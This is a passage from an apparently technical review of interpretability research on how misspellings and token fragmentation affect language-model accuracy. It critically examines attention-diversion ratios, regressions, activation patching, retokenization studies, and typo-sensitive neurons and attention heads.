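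The result also depended on the test. For Llama-3.2 on an inference task, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rate was about 77% with both methods. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between win rates, their measure of faithfulness, and how well the highlighted words matched the words people had marked as reasons.

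Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to the attention scores of function tokens, such as "the", "of" and commas, before the softmax in every head and layer of four models. This raised the average attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%. Prediction didn't improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, may have worsened in Llama-3.2-3B, and changed in both directions in OPT-1.3B, with almost no net effect. They conclude that average attention is largely descriptive, and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors.

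The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but looked for benefits at 40 to 90 tokens. They also ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds. Their largest bonus multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so a rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. Increasing attention to commas in every head may also have no effect even if attention to a particular word in a particular head is essential.

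### The standard of evidence for attention diversion

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model, task and type of input. They warn against asking whether it is faithful in every case, because any simplified account of a model will fail somewhere. For misspelled prompts, their proposal means finding out how many of the model's errors a shift in attention can explain.

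To test whether attention explains why typos mislead a model, researchers have to change the attention in a misspelled prompt while leaving the typos in place, and see whether the correct answer returns. A map of the weights isn't enough by itself, even if it covers every head, accounts for the size of the value vectors and treats sinks separately. To meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, the new weights should be close to ones the trained model produces itself, for instance on the clean prompt. Dangal and Shakya's experiment shows that researchers also need to confirm that attention has changed at the positions where they expect an effect.

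Such an intervention also needs a control. In a hypothetical example, typos cause 100 errors, and moving attention back to the relevant words corrects 40. If equally large changes in randomly chosen heads correct only 5, the result is strong evidence that diverted attention contributed to many of the errors. If they correct 38, most of the improvement does not depend on moving attention back to the relevant words.

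## Attention weights measured on misspelled prompts

In their 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues measured attention weights, which PromptRobust's maps did not contain. They used the same four open models and four benchmarks as in their accuracy tests. They reported a diversion ratio, the fraction of attention weight that falls on corrupted tokens, averaged over all attention layers.

### What the diversion ratio counts

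Zhu and colleagues define the ratio in words and give no formula. A natural way to write it is

$$D=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|Q|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in C}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

Here α is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* in head *h* of layer ℓ, *C* is the set of corrupted tokens, *L* is the number of attention layers, *H* is the number of heads in each layer, and *Q* is the set of positions whose attention is counted. Only the average over layers comes from the study, which doesn't state how the heads were combined or which positions *Q* contains.

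The choice of *Q* changes what the ratio measures. If *Q* is only the last position of the input, where the model begins its answer, the ratio measures how much of that position's attention goes to the fragments. If *Q* is every position, the ratio also includes attention between fragments of the same word. In "youneg", the attention weight from "neg" to "you" would count as diversion, although the model may need it to work out that the word is "young".

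When *Q* includes every position, the location of a typo matters too, because positions can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. If every position in a 60-token input spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the fifth token gets 4.3% of all attention and the fiftieth gets 0.3%, although each makes up 1.7% of the input. Random placement evens this out over many questions, but a single question can have a high ratio just because its typos come early.

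### The values, and where in the network they peak

The table shows the diversion ratio for letter swaps. The last two columns are rough estimates of the share of corrupted tokens, assuming a misspelled word takes up one or two tokens, every other word takes up one, and there is no other text.

| Words with typos | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Share if one token each | Share if two tokens each |
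|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.118 | 0.190 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.101 | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.148 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.451 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.299 | 0.527 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Keyboard noise gave somewhat lower ratios, from 0.144 for Llama to 0.448 for Qwen at the 30% rate. With fillers, the ratio stayed below 0.025 at every rate. This low value is hard to interpret because the study doesn't specify whether an inserted "um" counts as a corrupted token. If fillers don't count, the ratio is low almost by definition.

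On all four benchmarks, the ratio in Llama peaks in layers 11 to 15 and again in the last three of its 32 layers. In Qwen, the ratio is higher overall and rises toward the later attention layers. Some of Qwen's layers pass information between positions without attention weights, so its ratio describes only part of the network.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a GSM8K question that Llama correctly answered with 14 until keyboard noise changed its answer to 4. The typos lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens, and the fragments received 67% of the attention. That share is far above Llama's average ratio of 0.077 for keyboard noise at the same typo rate, and it comes from layers 12 to 15, which lie almost entirely within the first peak.

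### Whether fragments attract attention

A ratio of 0.30 is unremarkable if 30% of the tokens are corrupted. Zhu and colleagues say the ratio often exceeds the share of corrupted tokens and conclude that fragments act as "attention attractors", but they don't publish those shares. In the table's estimates, only Qwen's ratio is above the two-token share at every rate. Llama's ratio at the 30% rate is well below even the one-token share.

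These estimates are crude, since punctuation and any instructions without typos would lower the corrupted share. Attention sinks also complicate the comparison because they leave less attention for all the other tokens. If a sink held 60% of Llama's attention (an invented figure), the 0.172 on corrupted tokens would be 43% of what remained.

A better baseline is the attention the same words receive when spelled correctly, which the study reports among the technical checks for a later experiment. Corrupted fragments received 0.121 of the attention, and the matching positions in the clean prompt received 0.079. The swaps therefore increased attention to the affected words by about half, but nearly two thirds of the 0.121 was present without the typos. The study doesn't state which models or questions these two figures cover.

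Splitting a word into fragments is enough to cause part of the increase. In the earlier example with "a young swan", the intact word "young" had a score of 1 and a weight of 0.245. If "you" and "neg" each get the same score of 1, their combined weight is 0.393, even though neither fragment gets more weight than the whole word did.

Another check suggests that the total attention rose only because there were more fragments than original words. Zhu and colleagues copied the attention scores of the clean run into the misspelled run. When each fragment received the full score of its original word, the fragments held 0.145 of the attention, more than the 0.121 they held with their own scores. When the word's weight was divided among its fragments, they held 0.089, compared with 0.079 in the clean run, so the copying inflates the figures a little, but not enough to explain the difference between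 0.145 and 0.121. In this check, the average fragment attracted somewhat less attention than the intact word would have in its place.

### Separating fragmentation from length

A typo splits a word and makes the prompt longer, and the extra length could itself do harm. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five versions of 500 GSM8K problems, including one with enough neutral words added to match the length of the misspelled prompts. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens a perturbation introduces, divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

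| Version | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 0.686 |
| Neutral words, matched length | 62 | 0.010 | 0.662 |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 0.080 | 0.642 |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 0.682 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation, not length, causes the loss. The filler result suggests that four extra tokens do little harm. But the evidence for fragmentation is a 2-point gap between keyboard noise and neutral words, or 10 problems out of 500. The gap's standard error is about 3 points if the groups are treated as independent. Swaps also scored higher than the neutral words, despite eight times the fragmentation. The researchers acknowledge that the swap result doesn't fit and rely on a regression instead.

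These losses are much smaller than those in the study's main results, where the same model lost 18 points under keyboard noise and 28 under swaps. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The scores on clean prompts are almost identical (0.694 and 0.698), so easier questions or a different prompt template are unlikely explanations, and it is more likely that the typos differed.

The token counts also suggest that the length test used milder typos. A problem of 59 tokens has perhaps 45 to 50 words, so four or five should be misspelled, yet the typos added only three tokens. In another experiment with this model, where keyboard noise lowered accuracy by 38 points, the misspelled problems averaged about 75 tokens. According to the study, one of its other tests used a separately written program to make the typos, and the length test may have done so too. If its typos were milder, the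 length test is weak evidence about the much larger losses in the main results.

### Whether diversion predicts errors

Zhu and colleagues also found that, among questions the models answered correctly without typos, those they got wrong with typos had higher diversion ratios than those they still got right. The difference was clearest at low and moderate typo rates. PromptRobust did not make this comparison.

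They measured the strength of this link with logistic regression on 4,160 such cases, pooled across the four models, four benchmarks, four typo rates and both kinds of typo. The result for each predictor is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of an error change when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Predictor, tested alone | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 1.93 |
| Share of the clean prompt's tokens preserved | 0.58 |
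| Number of tokens added | 1.29 |
| Diversion ratio | 1.26 |

Suppose the chance of an error is 20%, or odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.93 raises the odds to 0.48 and the chance to 33%. An odds ratio of 1.26 raises the chance only to 24%. Diversion is therefore the weakest of the four predictors, although its effect is statistically significant.

When the regression includes both fragmentation and the number of added tokens, the odds ratio for fragmentation rises to 2.84 and that for added tokens falls to 0.61. The lower ratio is more likely to reflect the mix of benchmarks than a protective effect of longer prompts. BoolQ passages are long, so typos add many tokens to them, but models lose relatively few points on BoolQ.

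Pooling the typo rates creates a similar problem for all four predictors. A question with typos in 30% of its words has more fragments, more attention on them and more model errors than one with typos in 5%. Each predictor may therefore partly reflect the number of typos, and the study doesn't report this regression with the typo rate held constant.

Comparing the models provides no evidence that diversion matters. When swaps affected 10% of the words, Qwen and Llama both lost 28 points on GSM8K, although Qwen's average diversion ratio was three times Llama's (0.307 against 0.101). Zhu and colleagues describe Qwen's high ratio as consistent with its large loss, but Llama lost just as much with the lowest ratio of the four models.

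The benchmarks' order by diversion doesn't match their order by accuracy loss either. Llama had less diversion on GSM8K than on BoolQ but lost more accuracy on GSM8K, 18 points against 11 under keyboard noise and 28 against 8 under swaps. Adjusting for guessing reverses the order under keyboard noise, with losses of 26% on GSM8K and 33% on BoolQ. PIQA is a clearer exception because it had low diversion, like GSM8K, but Llama's adjusted loss there under keyboard noise was 67%, the largest of the four benchmarks.

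### Corrupted numerals

To find out what does predict errors, Zhu and colleagues ran another regression on 237 GSM8K cases that the models had answered correctly without typos, with swaps in 10% of the words. The predictors were whether a swap hit a number, the fraction of tokens corrupted, and the diversion ratio, and the regression allowed for differences between the models. Only whether a swap hit a number was a significant predictor. When one did, 77% of answers turned wrong, compared with 33% when none did, an odds ratio of about 6.8.

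The other two predictors in the regression may still have an effect. The odds ratio for the corrupted fraction was 1.41, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 3.45, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the odds of an error to more than a tripling. Attention on corrupted tokens usually increases with the number of them, and 237 cases are few for separating the effects of two correlated predictors.

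A swap that turns 48 into 84 also causes little or no fragmentation. Zhu and colleagues note, when they discuss repairs, that a corrupted numeral is still a valid numeral and too short to split. Their account of rare fragments therefore doesn't cover the typos that best predict errors on GSM8K. Attention isn't needed to explain an error from such a swap either, because a model that attends to 84 exactly as it would have attended to 48 will calculate with 84.

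Writing the same number in a different format can change a model's answer. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, rewrote 677 GSM8K problems by changing people's names or the format of the numbers. The answers of three models changed in 28.8% to 45.1% of cases, and new number formats consistently changed more answers than new names did.

### Typos in relevant and irrelevant text

In that regression, chance determined whether a typo hit a number, so Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment in which they chose where to put the typos. They used GSM-IC, a set of GSM8K problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each. An invented example is "A train travels at 60 miles an hour for two hours. The driver's uncle is 50 years old. How far does the train travel?" One version of each problem had typos in text needed for the answer, such as the sentence about the train, and another had them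 in an irrelevant passage of equal length, such as the sentence about the uncle.

Typos in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0). Typos in the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 6.2). Zhu and colleagues report that attention shifted to the fragments in both versions.

This result is hard to reconcile with PromptRobust's claim that misspelled words cause errors by drawing attention away from the text that matters. If that were so, typos in the sentence about the uncle should have done considerable harm, since all the attention they drew would have gone to irrelevant text. The experiment would be more decisive if the study gave the diversion ratio for each version, because the irrelevant fragments may have drawn less attention, or drawn it from other irrelevant words.

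Zhu and colleagues conclude that diverting attention from relevant text does more harm the harder that text is to replace. A quantity appears once in a problem and a reader can't guess it from the context, whereas a misspelled "travels" is easy to guess. But the results would be the same if diversion did no harm and the errors came from losing the information itself. The relevant text contains the numbers needed for the answer, so most of the 21-point loss may come from changed numbers. Repeating the experiment with typos only in ordinary words would show how much of that loss remains when the numbers are intact.

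### Errors from speech recognition and scanning

Fragmentation also does not predict the harm from other kinds of noise. Zhu and colleagues measured fragmentation when they tested Llama-3.3-70B with simulated speech-recognition and scanning errors. These are the results on 100 GSM8K problems, where the model scored 0.95 on clean prompts.

| Error | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 10% | 0.000 | 0.93 |
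| Speech recognition, 20% | 0.000 | 0.94 |
| Keyboard noise, 10% | 0.035 | 0.90 |
| Letter swaps, 10% | 0.048 | 0.79 |
| Scanning, 10% | 0.061 | 0.91 |
| Scanning, 20% | 0.154 | 0.93 |

Scanning errors at the 20% rate caused three times as much fragmentation as swaps but lowered scores by only 2 points, compared with 16 for swaps. On BoolQ, none of the errors had a noticeable effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is necessary but not sufficient for harm, and that the damage depends on whether the fragments follow patterns the model has seen in training.

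The study didn't measure how familiar the fragments were, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Swaps may have done more harm because they changed more numbers, which would also explain why they hurt accuracy on GSM8K but not on BoolQ. Fragmentation can't be strictly necessary for an error if changing 48 to 84 is enough to cause one. The study gives no diversion ratios for scanning errors. If attention to the fragments they produce rose as much as it did for swaps, while accuracy hardly changed, that would be further evidence against the attention claim.

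The Chinese results fit the fragmentation account better. At the 10% rate, fragmentation was 0.100 for keyboard noise, 0.047 for swaps and 0.026 for fillers, and the losses followed the same order (30 points, 13 points and none). But the Chinese keyboard noise replaces whole characters, so it removes information as well as changing the tokens.

### Splitting words without misspelling them

A cleaner test of fragmentation, called retokenization, splits the same text into different tokens, as in the earlier example of "young" cut into "y" and "oung".

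In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text either randomly into finer pieces than usual or into single characters. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%. With single characters, they kept 91%, 79% and 62%.

All four benchmarks from the typo experiments are among the 20, and Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. The table compares the model's losses in percentage points. The typos affect 10% of the words.

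| Benchmark | Random splits | Single characters | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 19.2 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| PIQA | 12.6 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 23.4 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| GSM8K | 11.7 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 27.8 |

Retokenization clearly does harm, so odd tokens alone can cause errors. But on GSM8K, misspelling one word in ten did more damage than either random splitting, which breaks up most of the longer words in a text, or single-character splitting, which breaks up every word of more than one letter. Most of the loss from typos on GSM8K therefore probably comes from something other than fragmentation, such as changed numbers. On BoolQ, typos did less damage than splitting. The comparison is only approximate, because the two studies used different prompts, and Llama's clean score on GSM8K was 82.0% in one and 69.8% in the other.

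In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared the effects of typos and retokenization. They made many altered versions of each problem and measured how often OLMo-2-7B solved at least one version. On both GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the model usually succeeded more often with misspelled versions than with retokenized ones.

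Several differences may explain why this disagrees with the GSM8K row in the table. Jain and colleagues' typos only replaced or doubled letters, so they never changed a digit. Their retokenized prompts were longer than the misspelled ones, which suggests they contained more fragments. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, retokenization harmed OLMo-2-7B's performance the most, and random splits lowered its GSM8K score by 23 points.

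Jain and colleagues also show that models learn to recognize retokenized text without special training. They gave OLMo-2-7B a retokenized passage followed by the same passage with normal tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Its average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token, fell from about 2.5 without the first copy to about 0.06 with it. The typical probability per token thus rose from 8% to 94%. As training progressed, both retokenization and typos shifted the vector at the end of the prompt less in every layer they examined except the last, where the shift grew.

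Sensitivity to retokenization also depends on the language, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026). Averaged over the languages tested, Gemma-3-12B lost about 10% of its score, Qwen3-8B about 11% and Llama-3.1-8B about 24%. Losses were larger for languages in which tokenizers already split text into more pieces. Training on varied splits of English text alone made the models more robust in other languages too.

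### Attention to fragments as repair

A model that can handle split words has to recombine the pieces somewhere, and attention is the step that moves information between positions. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this process in three models, using correctly spelled questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the vector at every position with the model's learned vectors for whole tokens, and counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position.

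Gemma-2-9B recovered up to 97% of the original tokens and lost only 4 to 8 points of accuracy on four question-answering tests. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same word in the early layers, both recovery and accuracy fell substantially. So some attention to fragments is necessary for the right answer, at least when words are spelled correctly. If the diversion ratio includes every position in the input, it counts this attention as diversion.

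The amount of recovery alone doesn't determine how well a model performs. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more of the original tokens than Qwen2.5-7B on every test, yet it lost 31 to 36 points while Qwen lost 2 to 9. Yang and colleagues found that tokens recovered in the early layers matter most. A misspelled word is also a harder case than a split one, because its fragments no longer spell the intended word.

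The model's attempts to repair misspelled words could produce the correlation between diversion and errors even if diversion did no harm. A badly garbled word may have more fragments for the model to combine, which raises the diversion ratio, and may be harder to recover, which raises the error rate. The lack of a significant effect among the 237 GSM8K cases also doesn't rule out that diverted attention causes some of the errors. If attention to fragments helps the model answer some questions correctly but causes errors on others, the two effects could cancel out in a regression.

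## What happens when attention or wording is restored

An intervention changes something inside the model to test whether the answer changes. It can therefore show whether attention on a typo's fragments causes an error or helps the model identify the intended word, which measuring attention alone can't do.

### Activation patching and the recovery score

A common intervention is activation patching, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes in its study of how models count letters. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on a corrupted version and replaces the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the right answer returns, the saved vector contained something the corrupted run lacked.

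*Lost in Reordering* (2026) applies this to reordered GSM8K questions, and selects only those that the model answers correctly in the original order and wrongly in the new one. This guarantees an error to undo, but it can't reveal right answers that the patch would spoil. The 2026 interventions by Zhu and colleagues keep all the sampled questions, so their results count both. They report the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

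$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{intervention}}-A_{\text{typos}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{typos}}}$$

A recovery of 100% means accuracy is back at its clean level, and 0% means the intervention did not change accuracy. Recovery can also fall below 0% if the intervention lowers accuracy further, or exceed 100% if accuracy rises above its clean level, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) notes for a similar score. Recovery is unstable when typos lower accuracy only slightly. If a model loses only 10 correct answers to typos, each answer gained or lost changes recovery by 10 percentage points.

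### Suppressing attention to unusual tokens

If typos mislead a model by drawing attention, turning that attention down should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 200 examples. They measured how far each token's vector *h<sub>j</sub>* lay from the average vector *h̄*, and reduced the attention on distant tokens:

$$s_j=\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert_2,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\sigma(-\lambda s_j)$$

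The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) lies between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.5 or 0.9. With λ = 0.5, a token at distance 2 keeps 27% of its attention, and one at distance 10 keeps 0.7%.

Accuracy fell, by up to 0.31 on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the fragments to reconstruct the intended words. Their conclusion would fit the finding that blocking attention between the characters of a split word lowers accuracy, but this experiment is poor evidence for it.

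The rule reduces a token's attention based on how unusual its vector is, whether or not the token contains a typo. Even a token exactly at the average loses half its attention, since σ(0) = 0.5. The formula doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1 again, so the whole attention step gets weaker. The first token, which often serves as an attention sink, also tends to have an unusual vector and would lose most of its share. Any of these effects could ruin a clean prompt too. Applying the same suppression to clean prompts would show how much damage it does, but Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test.

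They also tried a method they call attention calibration, which shifts attention away from tokens whose vectors have unusual lengths. With 100 examples per condition, accuracy fell from 64% to 61% on BoolQ with keyboard noise, from 83% to 82% on BoolQ with swaps, and from 22% to 18% on HellaSwag with keyboard noise. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, and both HellaSwag scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

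### Replacing the embeddings of fragments

Another intervention changes the fragments' embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for them before the first layer. Zhu and colleagues took 100 GSM8K questions with keyboard noise and looked for tokens that didn't appear within five positions of the same place in the clean question. They replaced each of these tokens' embeddings with the most similar embedding from that window of the clean question, provided the cosine similarity was above 0.3.

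Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.80 on the clean questions, 0.42 with typos and 0.52 after the replacements. Changing about three embeddings in a prompt of about 75 tokens therefore recovered 0.10 of the 0.38 drop, or 26%.

The procedure probably understates the effect of correct embeddings, because the fragment "neg" from "youneg" may resemble another nearby word more than "young", or may resemble no word in the window. However, the gain is 10 answers out of 100, and the study gives no uncertainty interval for it.

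New embeddings change the attention weights in every later layer, because the model computes its queries and keys from them. So the result can't be evidence about the embeddings "independent of any downstream attention dynamics", which is how Zhu and colleagues describe it. Separating the effects of embeddings and attention requires an experiment that controls both.

### The factorial experiment

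Zhu and colleagues designed such an experiment, in which the attention and the content of the tokens could each come from the clean or the misspelled question. It used 100 GSM8K questions per model, with swaps in 10% of the words:

1. Run the model on the clean question and save the attention scores of every head, before the softmax.
2. Match each token of the misspelled question to a clean one. If "young" has become "you" and "neg", both fragments match "young".
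3. Run the misspelled question with the clean attention scores in place of its own.
4. Run it with the clean embeddings in place of its own, so that "you" and "neg" both get the embedding of "young".
5. Run it with both replacements.
6. Compare the accuracy of these three runs with that of the unaltered misspelled run.

Copying a word's score to two fragments would double the word's influence, so Zhu and colleagues subtract ln *K* from the score when a word has *K* fragments. If "young" has a score of 1, each of its two fragments gets 1 − ln 2 = 0.307. Since *e*<sup>0.307</sup> = 1.359, the fragments together contribute 2.718 before the rescaling, the same as "young" does. When there was no typo to correct, the altered program gave exactly the same output as the ordinary model, which rules out some programming errors.

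For Llama, typos cost 34 correct answers out of 100. Clean attention alone lost another 14, a recovery of −14/34 = −41%. Clean content alone won back 19 (+56%), and both together won back 24 (+71%). If the effects simply added up, both together would have gained 19 − 14 = 5 answers. The other 19 are the interaction:

$$71\%-56\%-(-41\%)=56\%$$

The table shows the recovery for all four models, with 95% intervals from resampling the questions.

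| Restored | Llama (34 points lost) | Mistral (24 lost) | Gemma (22 lost) | Qwen (14 lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% (−88 to −8) | −25% (−87 to +10) | −59% (−164 to −3) | −164% (−625 to −64) |
| Content | +56% (+24 to +88) | +25% (−8 to +56) | −27% (−100 to +15) | +21% (−100 to +83) |
| Both | +71% (+41 to +103) | +54% (+17 to +94) | +45% (+9 to +79) | −50% (−300 to +18) |
| Interaction | +56% (+11 to +117) | +54% (+5 to +131) | +132% (+56 to +280) | +93% (+8 to +384) |

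The intervals are very wide, especially for Qwen, which lost only 14 answers, so every percentage is unstable. Zhu and colleagues left out BoolQ for the same reason, since typos lowered scores there by only 4 to 10 points. The results therefore rest on one task, one kind of typo and one typo rate.

### Whether attention and content are coupled

Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage content and attention together, and that neither can be repaired alone. The interaction is positive in all four models, with intervals that exclude zero. But a positive interaction doesn't mean that restoring both helps. Qwen answered seven fewer questions correctly with both replacements than with none. Its interaction is positive because it did worse still with clean attention alone, answering 23 fewer correctly.

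The attention row is the most useful for judging PromptRobust's claim. If typos caused errors only by drawing attention away from the relevant words, restoring it should have corrected some of those errors. Instead, accuracy fell in all four models, and in three of them the interval excludes zero. The imposed scores came from the model's own clean run, so they weren't arbitrary.

Zhu and colleagues say the harm occurs because well-aimed attention still retrieves the wrong content, such as a corrupted number. This explains why clean attention doesn't help, but not why it lowers accuracy. A model that reads 84 instead of 48 already makes that mistake under its own attention, so if accuracy falls further, replacing that attention must have destroyed something useful.

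One possible explanation is that imposing the clean attention scores on every head may have stopped the model from joining word fragments, and so from recovering words it otherwise would have. In the clean run, "young" was a single token, so no head needed to combine "you" with "neg", and the clean scores include no pattern for doing so.

A model may simply perform badly with any attention scores that don't fit its vectors. Zhu and colleagues could test this by importing scores from another misspelled version of the same question. If those did as much harm as the clean ones, the damage would come from replacing the scores at all. Restoring attention only in the middle and late layers, after most of the joining has taken place, would also help.

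The evidence that restoring content alone is insufficient is weaker. In Llama, restoring content alone recovered 19 of the 34 lost answers, and adding clean attention recovered only five more. Zhu and colleagues describe the content-only condition as clean embeddings under a corrupted attention pattern, but they don't mention holding the misspelled run's attention fixed. If the model recomputed its attention from the mostly clean embeddings, that would already have repaired much of the pattern.

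In that case, clean attention may have helped mainly by correcting a side effect of the method. When both fragments of "youneg" get the embedding of "young", the input in effect becomes "a young young swan". The clean scores, with their ln *K* correction, give the two copies together the weight of one word, which would improve accuracy even if typos had never diverted any attention.

Another test by Zhu and colleagues, which they call an oracle, supports this reading. They replaced the fragments of each misspelled word with its original tokens, without adjusting the attention, and all four models returned to their clean accuracy. The models produced the right attention once they received the right tokens, so restoring the content alone is sufficient when the restoration is exact.

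### Following the repair through the layers

The factorial experiment changed every attention head at once. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, instead patched clean vectors into corrupted inputs at individual positions and layers. Their main test model was a small transformer with ten attention layers and no feed-forward networks, which they trained to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then replaced some of the numbers.

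In the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the model's score for the right answer about 20 times as much as patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching clean positions had the larger effect. In the last layers, almost all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift when tested on corruptions that included words with shuffled letters, although the depth of the shift varied by task.

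Most of what a model can learn from a damaged word has thus moved elsewhere before the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the diversion ratio peaks twice, once in the last three layers. If that model works like the ones Garg and Beck tested, which included the closely related Llama-3-8B, much of the attention on fragments in those layers may have little effect on the answer. Averaging the ratio over all layers weights this attention the same as attention in layers where the model is still repairing words.

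Garg and Beck also switched off four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the small model. Accuracy hardly changed when averaged over the choice of layer, although one layer could still matter a great deal. The model still needs attention, since a network without feed-forward layers has no other way to combine the numbers, so the remaining layers probably compensated.

### Neurons that respond to typos

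Tsuji and colleagues used their test of naming words from definitions to search for the parts of a model that react to misspellings. They kept only definitions that the model handled correctly without typos. They began with neurons, the individual outputs inside the feed-forward networks, and compared each one's average activation *s<sub>n</sub>* on three versions of the text:

$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

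A neuron that averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.8 on correctly spelled but split text and 0.9 on typos scores only 0.1, because it mostly responds to the splitting. Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. For Gemma 2, they used 100 definitions to find these neurons. They then set the neurons' output to zero and tested the model on 4,900 other definitions, each with a typo in one important word. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. The set for the Llama models had only 1,000 definitions.

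| Model | Clean: all neurons | Clean: random off | Clean: typo neurons off | Typo: all neurons | Typo: random off | Typo: typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
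| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Removing typo neurons clearly hurts performance more than removing random ones, but it also hurts performance on clean text. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them lowered scores by 13 points on misspelled definitions and 16 on clean ones. The loss was larger on clean text in six of the ten models tested and larger on typos in three, all from the Qwen family. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process general grammar and word forms.

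The location of the neurons also varied, with many in the late layers of Llama and Qwen and many in the early layers of Gemma 2. Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that Gemma still got right with 100 that it now got wrong, and found more typo neurons about a quarter of the way through the network when Gemma was right. This suggests these layers help with repair, though the comparison involved no intervention.

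### Heads that spread their attention

To find attention heads that react to typos, Tsuji and colleagues measured how concentrated each head's weights are. For weights *p<sub>j</sub>* on *m* tokens, the measure is

$$c=\frac{1}{\log_2 m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\log_2(m\,p_j)$$

The measure equals 0 if all tokens get the same weight and 1 if a single token gets all the weight. Four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.32. As with the neurons, a head's score is its value on typos minus the larger of its values on clean and split text.

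The heads that changed most had negative scores, so their attention became more even when the text had a typo. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads fix typos by attending broadly to the context, without focusing on particular tokens. Fragments can still attract attention while the weights become more even. In the earlier example with invented numbers, splitting "young" into "you" and "neg" raised the word's share of the attention from 0.245 to 0.546, but the concentration of the weights fell from 0.24 to 0.15 because two tokens now shared the top weight.

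The measure therefore doesn't show where the attention went. It is also biased toward negative scores. For example, a head with a concentration of 0.50 on clean text, 0.46 on split text and 0.48 on typos scores −0.02, even though its concentration on typos lies between the other two.

Switching off the typo heads gave inconsistent results. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on typos fell from 0.86 to 0.75 without its three typo heads and to 0.80 without three random ones. In Gemma 2 27B, it fell from 0.95 to 0.67 without the typo heads but to 0.33 without random ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored below 0.10 either way.

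Tsuji and colleagues take this to mean that typo heads are less important in larger models. But they ran each experiment only once, and a single random selection may include a head that the model can't work without. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish heads that repair typos from heads that typos disrupt. One of the typo heads in Gemma 2 9B normally recognizes sentence boundaries and appears to be one that typos disrupt.

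### Repairing the text

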